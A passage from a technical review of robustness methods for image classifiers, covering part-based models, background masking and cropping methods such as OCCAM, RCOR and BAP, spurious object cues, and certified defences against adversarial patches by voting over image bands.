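Exact outlines were not essential either. Clean accuracy was 84.1% when the labels gave only a rectangle around each part and 82.6% when they gave only each part's centre, with no loss under attack. But on PASCAL-Part, a much smaller dataset, rectangles lowered clean accuracy from 77.3% to 66.2%.

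Adversarial training provides the resistance at this attack strength, since every model without it scored zero. Doubling the training set to 40,000 images, with no part labels, also improved resistance, raising ResNet-50's accuracy under attack to 41.9%, higher than that of the part model trained on 20,000. ResNet-50's clean accuracy rose only to 77.7%, far below the part model's.

### Checking how the parts connect

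ROCK, from Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, replaces the tiny classifier with rules. A bird's head should touch its torso, for example. After segmentation, the program keeps the largest connected patch of each part and checks which pairs touch. The score of category c is

S_c = Σ N_r · P_r / Σ N_r.

The sum in the denominator covers all the rules for the category, and the sum in the numerator covers only those that the picture satisfies. N_r is how often the connection occurs in the training pictures, and P_r is the segmenter's total confidence over the two parts. Suppose "bird" has two rules, "head touches torso", which occurs 90 times, and "torso touches wing", which occurs 60 times. If only the head and torso touch, with a total confidence of 200, the score for "bird" is 90 × 200 / (90 + 60)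 = 120.

Without adversarial training, ROCK scored 80.7% on clean images in ten PASCAL-Part categories and 23.3% under AutoAttack with ε = 1/255. An ordinary classifier with nearly the same network scored 80.0% and 3.9%. These results are consistent with the zeros in the earlier table, which came from an attack eight times as strong. ROCK's score had already fallen to 5.7% at ε = 2/255.

The rules appear to matter. Under a slightly weaker attack, at 1/255, a segmenter trained on whole objects scored 14.4%, one trained on parts scored 19.4%, and one that used both parts and rules scored 27.5%. But a rule is either satisfied or not, so an attacker cannot use gradients to work out how to break it. The eight-point gain from adding rules could therefore come from better recognition or from the rules making the attack less effective.

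Li and colleagues designed five adaptive attacks to address this problem, including one that ignores the yes-or-no step and attacks the rest of the score. They also tried attacks that need no gradients, but these were too weak to rule the problem out. One left ROCK at 60.5% with ε = 4/255, although a gradient attack had reduced it to 8.6% with ε = 2/255. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, which shares two authors with the ROCK paper, that ROCK's robustness may be overestimated for this reason. With adversarial training on 125 PartImageNet categories, ROCK scored 17.3% at ε = 8/255, against 11.5% for ResNet-50, but ROCK's score may be overestimated for the same reason.

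ROCK followed shape more than ordinary networks did. In a test with pictures of people repainted with the texture of dogs, where the only possible answers were "person" and "dog", ResNet-50 chose "person" 22.8% of the time and ROCK chose it 45.9% of the time. ROCK was also more accurate on images with most kinds of damage, though not motion blur or zoom blur. Its designers say it cannot handle objects without parts, such as a basketball.

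### Blacking out everything but the object

An earlier test, in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues, 2019), used a coarser division, into object and background, and set every background pixel to black before classification. The test used small MS-COCO photographs of ten kinds of object, with hand-drawn masks, and photographs of German traffic signs, with masks made by a program that relied on colour and position. The attack had ten steps and ε = 8/255.

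| Training | Objects, full picture | Objects, masked | Signs, full picture | Signs, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, attacked | 2.3% | 3.0% | 18.7% | 38.4% |
| Adversarial, clean | 61.5% | 72.9% | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| Adversarial, attacked | 30.8% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 64.6% |

The 23-point gain on adversarially trained object classifiers is larger than any in the PartImageNet tests, but Vaishnavi and colleagues assumed that the masks were known and correct, and they let the attacker change only the object's pixels, about 56% of each MS-COCO picture. Such an attack combines tiny changes to many pixels, so excluding almost half of them should weaken it whether or not the background was misleading.

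A correct mask also gives the classifier the object's true outline, which this attacker could not alter. The experiment included no control in which the network saw the full picture and the attacker could change only the object. Vaishnavi and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what masks could achieve. Without adversarial training, even perfect masks left the object classifier at 3%.

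### The segmenter as the new target

In use, a network has to predict the mask, and an attacker can target that network. Sitawarin and colleagues found that successful attacks on their part maps left the outlines of the parts and the border with the background largely correct, but relabeled most of the object's pixels as parts of another category. For example, a bird's head might keep its shape but be labeled as a reptile's head.

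This result only partly supports the fourth claim, that the grouping step is reliable. The grouping remained reliable, but the model still failed because the same network also labels the groups. The two-stage design has moved the vulnerable labeling decision from the classifier to the segmenter.

The outlines held up because the segmenter was adversarially trained. Under direct attack, segmenters with ordinary training labelled fewer than 10% of pixels correctly, while adversarially trained ones labelled 63% to 66% correctly. The fourth claim therefore fails here for a segmenter with ordinary training.

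Sitawarin and colleagues also tried attacks designed for the two stages. Adding the segmentation error to the attacker's objective made the attack weaker, because it was then partly optimizing for errors that did not change the predicted class. Fooling the segmenter first and then attacking the whole model lowered the downsampled model's accuracy to no less than 44.0%, while AutoAttack had lowered it to 39.4%. Gradients pass through every step of this model, so its results are more trustworthy than ROCK's. Its accuracy fell to 1.1% at ε = 32/255, as it should if the attack works properly.

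Newer work on segmenters deals more with whole street scenes than with object parts. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026) tested 14 segmenters by damaging only some areas of each picture and measuring the errors inside and outside them. When moderate noise covered half of each picture, DeepLabV3 with a ResNet labelled 40.3% of the noisy half correctly and 67.6% of the clean half, down from 80.6% on undamaged pictures. SegFormer, a transformer, scored 60.2% on the noisy half and 79.1% on the clean half, so the damage hardly spread to the clean half.

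The ranking reversed under attack. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues perturbed a square 100 pixels wide in the middle of the picture, with ε = 16/255. In one example, a transformer's accuracy outside the square fell from 73% to 25%. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet resisted much better. They attribute both results to self-attention, which lets a transformer draw on clean areas but also lets a small attacked area affect the whole picture. Their scores under attack combine the errors from several attacks on the same square, so the scores measure the worst case for each pixel, not the effect of any single perturbation.

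These segmenters had no adversarial training and did not label animal parts, so the numbers do not carry over to part-based classifiers. They do show that damage to one area of a picture can cause errors in the region map far from that area, and that a segmenter chosen for its resistance to noise may be a poor choice against an attacker. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) still describes existing segmenters as significantly vulnerable. Its attack starts with the pixels the segmenter is least confident about and spreads to the more confident ones, and adversarial training on such pictures improved resistance. Robustness is also harder to prove for segmenters than for classifiers. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), an existing method must run the segmenter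 many times per picture, which is a heavy computational load for networks that already need a lot of memory.

### The price of part labels

Outlining parts is slow. Li, Liu and colleagues built PartImageNet++, a dataset with 100 pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and more than 3,300 types of part. Fifty people spent a total of about 8,000 hours outlining parts in the 91,000 new pictures, or roughly five minutes per picture. At that rate, outlining parts in all 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures would take over 110,000 hours.

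General-purpose segmenters do not yet replace this work, judging by the examples in the same paper. SAM, a widely used model that outlines objects without naming them, did poorly where the edge between two parts was faint, as on a camel. VLPart, which names parts, gave reasonable names only for parts in its training data.

However, a segmenter trained on some of the pictures can label the rest. Sitawarin and colleagues used outlines for only 2,000 of their 20,000 training pictures and had another segmenter label the other 18,000. The part model scored 84.9% on clean pictures and 39.8% under attack, almost the same as with a full set of outlines.

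PartImageNet++ made it possible to try this on all of ImageNet. Li and colleagues trained a segmenter on the 100,000 outlined pictures, used it to label the rest, and compared three adversarially trained models. The first was a plain ResNet-50, the second used two stages, and the third was a ResNet-50 with small extra layers that predicted the parts during training. They removed these layers after training, so in use the third model is an ordinary classifier that does no segmentation.

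| Model | Weights in use | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Two stages | 60.9 million | 67.3% | 38.7% | 13.0% |
| Part labels in training only | 25.6 million | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

The model that does not segment pictures when in use performed best, consistent with the earlier finding that the narrow channel adds little. With or without adversarial training, it also outperformed the plain network on nearly all kinds of ordinary image damage and on four sets of unusual pictures.

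The gains are far smaller than on PartImageNet's 11 classes. On 10,000 test pictures, a score near 38% has a sampling error of about one point either way, which is as large as the gain. But testing the models on the same pictures makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Part labels may add less when the training set is larger, but when Sitawarin and colleagues doubled theirs, the part model's lead barely changed. The stronger baseline and the finer categories could also explain the smaller gains.

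The gain also depends on details of the method. Three variants that used the part labels in slightly different layers scored between 36.9% and 37.1% at 4/255, below the plain network. A model trained with only the hand-drawn outlines, without machine-made labels for the other pictures, scored 33.0%.

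## Separating the object from its background

In the experiments with part labels, most of the benefit came from locating the whole object, so a simpler option is to divide a picture into just the object and its background. This should remove shortcuts in the background, but not those on the object itself.

Vaishnavi and colleagues tested this idea with masks they assumed were correct. Newer segmenters can outline objects in pictures unlike their training data, so researchers have since tested the idea with automatic masks. Outlining the objects has turned out to be easier than deciding which one the classifier should name.

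### How OCCAM works

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, present OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks), which uses existing networks and needs no further training. It has five steps:

1. Propose masks. A segmenter divides the picture into objects without naming them. The main one is HQES (High-Quality Entity Segmentation), trained on about 151,000 pictures. OCCAM discards tiny masks, masks in more than 30 pieces, and masks that cover at least six of eight points on the picture's border (the corners and the middles of the sides), which are probably background.
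2. Blank out the rest. For each remaining mask, paint everything outside it grey, cut out a square around the object and enlarge it to full size.
3. Encode each of these new pictures separately, for instance with CLIP.
4. Choose the mask that most likely shows the object to be named.
5. Classify the picture made from that mask, and ignore the others.

For a photograph of a cow beside a parasol on a beach, this gives two pictures, one of the cow on grey and one of the parasol on grey. Neither includes the sand, but step 4 still has to select the picture of the cow.

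Rubinstein and colleagues make that choice in two ways. One picks the mask for which the classifier gives the true label the highest probability. Nobody has the true label in practice, and they use this version to measure the quality of the masks separately from the quality of the choice. The other version needs no label. It runs five CLIP models on every mask and averages the entropy of their answers,

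H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability of category c. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one category, which suggests that the mask shows something the model recognises.

### Choosing the object without the answer

The table shows the results for a large CLIP model with HQES masks. ImageNet-D contains generated pictures of objects in unlikely places, such as plates in a swimming pool. UrbanCars shows cars pasted onto city or country scenes next to a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

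| Test | Whole picture | Mask chosen with the true label | Mask chosen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 96.0% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-9, swapped backgrounds | 91.9% | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6% | 68.0% | 60.4% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 100.0% | 95.2% |

The paper's main results use the true label. Without it, the gain on Waterbirds falls from 12.4 points to 3.2, and the method does worse than plain CLIP on ImageNet-9. It keeps most of its gains only on ImageNet-D and UrbanCars.

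Using the true label to choose the mask can make a classifier look far more accurate than it is. Suppose a classifier guesses at random between two categories for each of five masks. At least one guess will be right with probability 1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97%, so choosing a mask with a right guess whenever there is one raises the classifier's expected accuracy from 50% to about 97%.

Rubinstein and colleagues checked how much using the label to choose the mask inflates CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds, where the true outlines of the birds are available. CLIP scored 96.7% with the true outlines and 96.0% with masks chosen using the label. The label-based rule picked something other than the bird in only 5 of 100 sampled pictures. So 96% is a fair estimate of the accuracy a perfect choice of mask would give on Waterbirds, but the check does not cover the other datasets.

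Simpler selection rules can reduce accuracy. Selecting by a single CLIP model's highest confidence lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 78.6%, five percentage points below CLIP without masks.

Entropy looked much better in a separate test on ImageNet, where it ranked a real object above a background region 89.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the probability of the true label. The final accuracies probably still differ so much for two reasons. First, the object has to outrank every other region, and a 90% chance of outranking each of four other regions becomes 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% for all four if the comparisons are independent. Second, a wrong mask chosen using the true label is one that happens to favour the right answer, while a wrong mask chosen by entropy may be one that the models confidently misclassify.

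### What remains when the background is gone

Waterbirds, ImageNet-9 and UrbanCars use composite images, so they may exaggerate the problem. CounterAnimals uses real photographs of 45 kinds of animal, grouped by whether the background is common for that animal (polar bears on snow) or rare (polar bears on dirt). CLIP models do worse on the rare backgrounds. The paper that introduced the dataset presents this as evidence that the models rely on backgrounds.

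Greying out the background reduced the gap for the large CLIP model from 15.0 points to 8.5, or to 8.8 when the mask was chosen without using the true label. For some other CLIP models, the gap hardly changed. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that spurious backgrounds contribute to the gap but may not be its main cause, because the pictures with rare backgrounds may simply be harder to classify, by roughly 8 to 10 points.

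This reading is plausible, but masking the background does not remove every effect of the setting. A polar bear on dirt may be dirtier, lit differently or posed differently than one on snow. These differences appear in the animal's own pixels, so they remain after masking.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They group the squares of a picture by how similar CLIP's internal vectors for them are, then stop the network from attending to one group at a time. The more this weakens the match between picture and label, the more the answer depends on that group. Comparing the important groups with an outline of the object shows whether an error came mainly from the object or from the background.

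The tested CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the pictures with common backgrounds and 46.6% of those with rare ones. Backgrounds caused 6.23% of the errors on the first set and 7.26% on the second, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the pictures in each set. These errors would therefore account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. In most of its errors, the model confused similar categories, such as jaguar and cheetah.

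That is much less than the 6.5 points that masking removed in OCCAM. The models differ in size, but the method may also undercount errors caused by the background. Suppose CLIP scores jaguar and cheetah almost equally based on a spotted coat, and the surrounding grassland determines which scores higher. The answer still depends mostly on the animal, so the method counts the error as object-driven.

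Agarwal and colleagues found a larger effect when they used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 different settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with almost no drop for some categories and a drop of more than 50 points for others. The editing may have altered the objects too, so this is probably an overestimate. CLIP does rely on backgrounds, but the gap on CounterAnimals is a poor measure of how much.

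### Cropping and the effect of zoom

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, propose a method called RCOR that crops the object but also keeps the whole picture. A detector draws boxes around anything that looks like an object and gives each box k a score w_k for how object-like it is. The classifier then labels each crop, with confidence p_k, and RCOR picks the crop with the highest product w_k · p_k. It uses that crop's label if

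w_k · p_k > w₁ · p_full,

where w₁ is the highest object score in the picture and p_full is the classifier's confidence on the whole picture. Otherwise it uses the label of the whole picture.

Suppose the box around the cow on the beach has an object score of 0.5 and the classifier is 80% confident that it shows a cow. The box then scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The box around the parasol scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so RCOR picks the cow. If the classifier labels the whole picture "seashore" with 70% confidence, the whole picture scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, which is less than 0.40, so the answer is "cow". At 90% confidence it would score 0.45, and the answer would be "seashore".

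RCOR never uses the true label, so its results reflect practical use better than OCCAM's headline figures do. Janouskova and colleagues tested it on a small ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet and on SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP. The last column gives accuracy on the CounterAnimals pictures with rare backgrounds.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | Rare backgrounds |
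|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, whole picture | 82.4% | 10.4% | 25.7% | 33.9% | 71.6% |
| ConvNeXt, centre crop | 82.9% | 13.8% | 37.5% | 33.7% | 76.7% |
| ConvNeXt, object crop | 82.2% | 30.0% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 77.6% |
| ConvNeXt, RCOR | 83.4% | 25.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% | 77.7% |
| SigLIP 2, whole picture | 82.1% | 60.9% | 60.7% | 85.6% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2, object crop | 77.2% | 64.6% | 59.4% | 81.7% | 83.0% |
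| SigLIP 2, RCOR | 82.4% | 65.9% | 64.0% | 86.1% | 84.3% |

Cropping to the object nearly tripled ConvNeXt's accuracy on ImageNet-A, but it lowered SigLIP 2's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet by five points. Combining the crop with the whole picture recovered that loss and kept much of the gain on the harder sets. Some of the improvement comes simply from combining two predictions, as Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge.

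A centre crop can provide much of the gain from cropping to the object, even though it just cuts off the picture's edges and enlarges the rest without locating the object. Centre cropping is standard in testing, but Janouskova and colleagues left it out of their whole-picture baseline. On ObjectNet, it alone provides 11.8 of the 13.6 points gained by cropping to the object, and on the rare backgrounds it provides 5.1 of 6.0. On ImageNet-A it provides only 3.4 of 19.6 points, so the detector does contribute there.

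Even on ImageNet-A, the gain from cropping doesn't show that the background misled the network, because cropping to a small object also enlarges it, which gives the network more detail. OCCAM greys out the background and enlarges the object in one step, so its results are ambiguous in the same way.

OCCAM's experiment with AlphaCLIP comes closest to a test without zoom. AlphaCLIP is a variant of CLIP that receives the mask as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue, so the picture keeps its background and scale. With masks chosen without the true label, its accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 23.5% to 44.7%, a gain about half as large as CLIP's from greying and cropping. Marking the object therefore helps even when it isn't enlarged. The rest of CLIP's gain could come from the zoom or from the more complete removal of the background, and this comparison can't separate the two.

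Stronger networks gain less from RCOR. For EVA-02, a large supervised network, it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 2.4 points, compared with 15.3 for the small ConvNeXt, and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 90.1% to 89.3%. Janouskova and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the detector. When they gave it the true label as a hint, EVA-02's combined accuracy rose to 90.3% on ImageNet and 73.2% on ImageNet-A, although the hint also reveals part of the answer.

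Last-layer retraining is an alternative to RCOR that doesn't need a detector when the classifier is used. On ImageNet-R, RCOR improved a ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.1 points, and retraining on ordinary and repainted pictures improved it by 3.4. On ordinary ImageNet, RCOR raised accuracy by 2.9 points, while retraining lowered it by 1.5. However, RCOR's baseline was 1.4 points lower, possibly because of the missing centre crop.

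### Grouping that a model learns for itself

OCCAM and RCOR attach a separate segmenter or detector to the classifier. Grouping can also develop inside the classifier, but Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, found that CLIP is poor at locating objects. When they compared the vector at each image position with a list of labels, the best match was typically the main object everywhere, even in the sky around a bird.

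Their model, CLIPpy, keeps CLIP's training on pictures and captions but changes two main things. It starts from encoders that have already learned from other tasks, including an image encoder trained without labels. It also summarises the picture differently. If X(i, d) is the value of feature d at position i, the summary is

x_d = max over i of X(i, d).

Training corrects each feature only at the position where its value is highest. Birds appear in different places across pictures, but the captions all mention a bird. Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest that the easiest way to match pictures with captions is to let the positions on the bird determine the features for "bird".

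With the same starting weights, taking the maximum instead of using CLIP's extra token raised the overlap with hand-drawn outlines from 4.1% to 50.1%, even though the model had never trained on outlines. Accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 60.2% to 59.0%.

Ranasinghe and colleagues then tested CLIPpy on Waterbirds, again without training on the dataset, and compared it with a CLIP model that they had trained themselves:

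| | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.2% | 48.1% | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| CLIPpy | 76.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% | 80.0% |

On Waterbirds, CLIP lost 32 to 33 points when the background did not match the bird, and CLIPpy lost 2 to 4. This is a striking result for a model that receives no masks, but it comes from one artificial dataset. The two models also differ in both their starting weights and how they summarize the image. The tests that varied these separately measured ImageNet accuracy and outline quality, so they don't show which change made CLIPpy robust on Waterbirds. Because CLIPpy takes maxima, it might also be as vulnerable as SuiT to a small planted cue.

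Waterbirds scores from different papers are hard to compare because the choice of model and class names can affect them as much as the methods under test. CLIP's worst-group accuracy without any remedy is 38.8% here and 83.6% in OCCAM's tests. In the OCCAM tests, Rubinstein and colleagues used a larger model and had it choose among bird species names, which they then sorted into waterbirds and landbirds.

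Slot-based models build the grouping into the network's design. They describe a picture with a small set of vectors, called slots, which compete over several rounds to account for different parts of it. A decoder is trained to rebuild the picture, or features computed from it, from the slots alone. Ideally, each slot learns to describe one object without object outlines being used in training. Rubinstein and colleagues cite studies of how such models handle changed conditions, including one by Dittadi and colleagues (2022) on segmentation rather than classification.

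When Rubinstein and colleagues put masks from FT-Dinosaur, a recent slot-based model, into OCCAM, it did worse than HQES:

| Mask chosen without the true label | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 83.6% | 91.9% | 17.6% |
| FT-Dinosaur | 83.8% | 84.0% | 52.4% |
| HQES | 86.8% | 88.6% | 60.4% |

HQES also outlined objects much more accurately than FT-Dinosaur in artificial scenes with 11 to 23 objects, with an average overlap of 63.8% against 29.9%. But HQES learned from outlines and FT-Dinosaur did not, so the comparison is more useful for choosing a tool than for judging which idea is better. The comparison also uses FT-Dinosaur's slots only as masks, and a classifier that worked directly from the slot vectors might do better or worse. Rubinstein and colleagues note that little evidence yet supports many of the benefits claimed for slot-based models.

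### Taking the background out of the embedding

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, May 2026) describes Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP), which uses masks to prepare the training pictures but not to classify new ones. This avoids having to choose an object in each new picture.

The method relies on an approximate property of models like CLIP. The vector z for a picture of a bird in a forest is close to the sum of a vector for the bird and a vector for the forest:

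z ≈ v_bird + v_forest.

To test this, Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto backgrounds 300,000 times and measured the cosine similarity between the two sides. The similarity averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels. High values are partly expected because the vectors for all natural pictures point in broadly similar directions.

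BAP then works in two stages. The first pastes each cut-out object onto K random backgrounds and averages the vectors from the original encoder, which gives

a ≈ v_object + (1/K) · Σ v_background.

As K grows, the second term approaches the average of all backgrounds, which is the same for every object and therefore carries no information about the category. The variance due to the particular backgrounds shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The average a, scaled to length 1, is the object's "anchor". In the second stage, the encoder trains on the same object against new random backgrounds until the vectors it produces line up with the anchor.

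Both stages are necessary. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two arbitrary vectors, one per class, the encoder still ignored backgrounds in artificial pictures, with a worst-group accuracy of 90.2%. On real photographs, worst-group accuracy fell to as low as 11.7% because the arbitrary vectors contain no information about what the objects look like.

For the main test, they froze each encoder and trained a simple classifier on top of it on the Waterbirds dataset. In one version, 95% of the training birds appeared on their usual background, and in the other all of them did. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The middle row shows a control trained on the same pasted pictures with ordinary category labels.

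| | CLIP, 95% | CLIP, 100% | SigLIP 2, 95% | SigLIP 2, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Same pictures, ordinary training | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

Last-layer retraining reached 91.3% and 92.2% in the 95% version, nearly the same as BAP. It can't work in the 100% version, which has no birds in unusual places to retrain on. BAP does work there, but only because its encoder has already seen birds on random backgrounds. Those birds came from the same collection as the birds in Waterbirds, so the preparation closely resembles the test. The control had the same advantage but scored much lower, which shows that the anchors also help.

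Tests on real photographs make the result more convincing. Zaazou and Thomas report gains of over 10 points in worst-group accuracy on pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimals. Performance at telling cars from trucks improved by 30 points, even though the pasted pictures included no trucks. However, on a test of recognising men and women in stereotypical settings, the SigLIP 2 control scored 76.2%, slightly above the 75.8% for BAP at 95%.

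BAP doesn't need accurate outlines. On the 100% version of Waterbirds, CLIP still reached about 90% with outlines that were too wide or too narrow, and 82.5% with plain boxes. This fits the part-model finding that region labels can help during training even if the model doesn't segment images when it is used. But BAP can't help when the misleading cue is on the object itself, and it deliberately weakens the encoder's ability to recognise backgrounds.

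### When the background is evidence

One objection to all these methods is that an object's surroundings often help to identify it. Janouskova and colleagues show a crop that a small CLIP model labelled "plug" with 46% confidence. Given the whole picture, the model correctly labelled it "car" with 80% confidence.

The effect also shows up across whole datasets. On photographs of fungi, a ConvNeXt scored 47.6% on whole pictures and 45.0% on crops, even after training on crops. BioCLIP, a CLIP model for biology, fell from 18.6% to 13.6%. Fungus species grow in particular habitats, so bark or moss in the background is evidence about the species. The boxes were also less accurate on this dataset, which may explain part of the drop.

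A classifier can separate the object from its context and still use both. RCOR's combination of crop and whole picture reached 48.2% accuracy on the fungi, slightly above the whole picture alone. In another experiment, the researchers supplied the habitat as a written record and adjusted each species' probability by how often the species occurs in that habitat. This raised accuracy from 44.0% to 48.2% for a network that saw only crops. A user can inspect or switch off such a record, which is hard to do with what a network has learned from backgrounds.

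But combining predictions from the whole picture and the crop brings some of the shortcut back. On Spawrious, which ties each dog breed to one kind of background in training and changes the backgrounds in the test, a ConvNeXt scored 37.9% on whole pictures, 94.3% on crops and 83.0% with both. RCOR uses whichever prediction is more confident, and a network that has learned a shortcut can be very confident when it is wrong. The value of context depends on whether its link to the label will hold in new conditions, which can't be determined from the picture alone.

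### Shortcuts that are whole objects

Grouping pixels into regions may not help when the misleading cue is a whole object rather than scattered pixels or background, because even a perfect segmenter would outline that object as neatly as the target. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes a network that detects tennis rackets. The network was right on 86.6% of pictures that contained both a racket and a person, but on only 41.2% of those with a racket and no person. Hiding the people in pictures that had both changed the network's answer 63% of the time.

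Such cues are common in ImageNet. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found 322 cues that are enough to trigger a category when its object is absent, and these affected 233 of the 1,000 categories. Bird feeders, for example, are visible in about 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds. Four ImageNet networks gave the label "hummingbird" to pictures of feeders without any bird and to pictures of bees on a feeder.

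This could make OCCAM choose the wrong object. If the bee and the feeder have separate masks and the network's confidence is higher for the feeder, OCCAM would select the feeder and label the image "hummingbird". Greying out everything else would not help, because it would hide the bee.

OCCAM's results on UrbanCars partly address this problem. The fire hydrant or cow beside each car is also a whole object, yet worst-group accuracy rose from 87.2% to 95.2% without using the true label. But CLIP was choosing among models of car, so its prediction for a hydrant alone was probably spread across them, which allowed the entropy rule to discard the hydrant. The rule would not discard the wrong object if the network had learned to predict a category confidently from it.

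A stronger reply is that outlining a cue makes it easier to test and remove. Plumb and colleagues use the outlines to edit the training set. Suppose it has 90 pictures with both a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person and 90 with neither. Adding or removing objects in copies of these pictures can bring every group to 90, so that the presence of a person no longer predicts a racket. The edits need care, because if grey boxes cover people only in pictures with rackets, the box itself becomes a shortcut. Networks retrained this way relied less on the misleading objects and did better on two other datasets.

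Neuhaus and colleagues remove such cues without outlines or retraining. They split a category's score into a sum of components and show a person the pictures that activate each component most strongly. If a component responds to feeders, they subtract its contribution whenever it would raise the score for "hummingbird". They report that this has a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy. The first inspection of all 1,000 categories took about 13 hours. Both methods still need a person to decide what isn't part of the object, such as a feeder near a hummingbird or a player holding a racket.

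## Classifying regions separately and voting

Superpixels, part maps and object masks all depend on first finding the regions in each picture, and an error or attack at that step carries over to the classifier. A cruder method cuts every picture the same way, wherever the object is, then classifies each piece separately and counts the votes. This makes it possible to prove that a certain kind of attack can't change the answer.

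### A sticker instead of a faint change

An adversarial patch changes the pixels in one small area of a picture by any amount. Brown, Mané and colleagues designed patches that an attacker can print and place anywhere in a scene (*Adversarial Patch*, 2017). When they put a "toaster" sticker on a table, a classifier labelled the photograph a toaster with 99% confidence.

A whole-image perturbation changes every number in the picture slightly, while a patch changes a few numbers as much as the attacker likes. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, changing all 150,528 numbers by 4/255 shifted the score by up to 2.4. A 32×32-pixel patch has only 3,072 numbers, about 2% of the total. If each can move by half its full range, the score shifts by 3,072 × 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 1.5, so the two attacks are about equally strong.

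*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) gives two further reasons why deep networks are vulnerable to patches. First, the receptive field of a ResNet-50 is nominally 483 pixels wide, more than the whole picture, so a patch can influence most positions. Second, the network takes a plain average over positions, in which a few extremely large values can outweigh everything else. Xiang and colleagues checked which label the network would give at each position before averaging. A patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of wrong labels from 59.9% to 84.4%, and 99.9% of the final answers were wrong.

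Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, found that patches designed for convolutional networks also fool vision transformers, though how well a model resists them depends strongly on its pretraining.

### Why counting votes allows a proof

Certified robustness is a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given prediction. The proof also covers adaptive attacks, against which defences without a proof have often failed. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, mention one patch defence that was the best of its kind until a new attack cut its accuracy on ImageNet to 14%.

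Their own method classifies narrow vertical bands:

1. Keep a band b pixels wide and replace the rest of the picture with a special "no data" value.
2. Run a network, trained on such bands, on what is left. It votes for every category whose score passes a threshold, or for none.
3. Repeat this for every starting column, wrapping around at the edge. A picture 224 pixels wide gives 224 bands.
4. Return the category with the most votes.

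Suppose a patch m pixels wide starts at column i. A band that starts at column x overlaps it only if x lies between i − b + 1 and i + m − 1, which leaves m + b − 1 possible values. All other bands contain exactly the same pixels as before, so their votes can't change. At worst, each affected band takes a vote from the leading category and gives one to its closest rival, which shortens the lead by two. The answer is therefore safe if

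lead > 2(m + b − 1).

Ties go to the lower-numbered category, so a lead of exactly 2(m + b − 1) is also enough if the leading category has the lower number.

With b = 19 and m = 32, a patch can change at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 votes, so the lead must exceed 100. If "cow" has 165 votes and "horse" has 59, the lead is 106, and the worst possible patch still leaves "cow" ahead by 115 to 109. If the votes are 160 and 64, the lead is 96, and an attacker who controlled all 50 votes could make "horse" win by 114 to 110.

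The proof treats the network as a black box, so it holds for any network and any pattern on the patch. It also doesn't depend on the patch's height, so it covers a stripe 32 pixels wide that runs from the top to the bottom of the image.

The proof requires fixed regions. If an algorithm such as SLIC drew them, a patch could shift boundaries outside its own area and change more than 50 votes. Fixed bands ignore the picture's content, so they satisfy the fourth claim, that the grouping step is reliable.

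Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks. A patch overlaps (m + b − 1)² of the possible blocks b pixels wide. In the same example, that is 2,500 of 50,176 blocks, or 5%, compared with 22% of bands. But the network has only 361 pixels to classify from in each block, compared with 4,256 in a band, and checking every block takes 50,176 runs of the network. Bands gave better certified results, though the difference was small on CIFAR-10.

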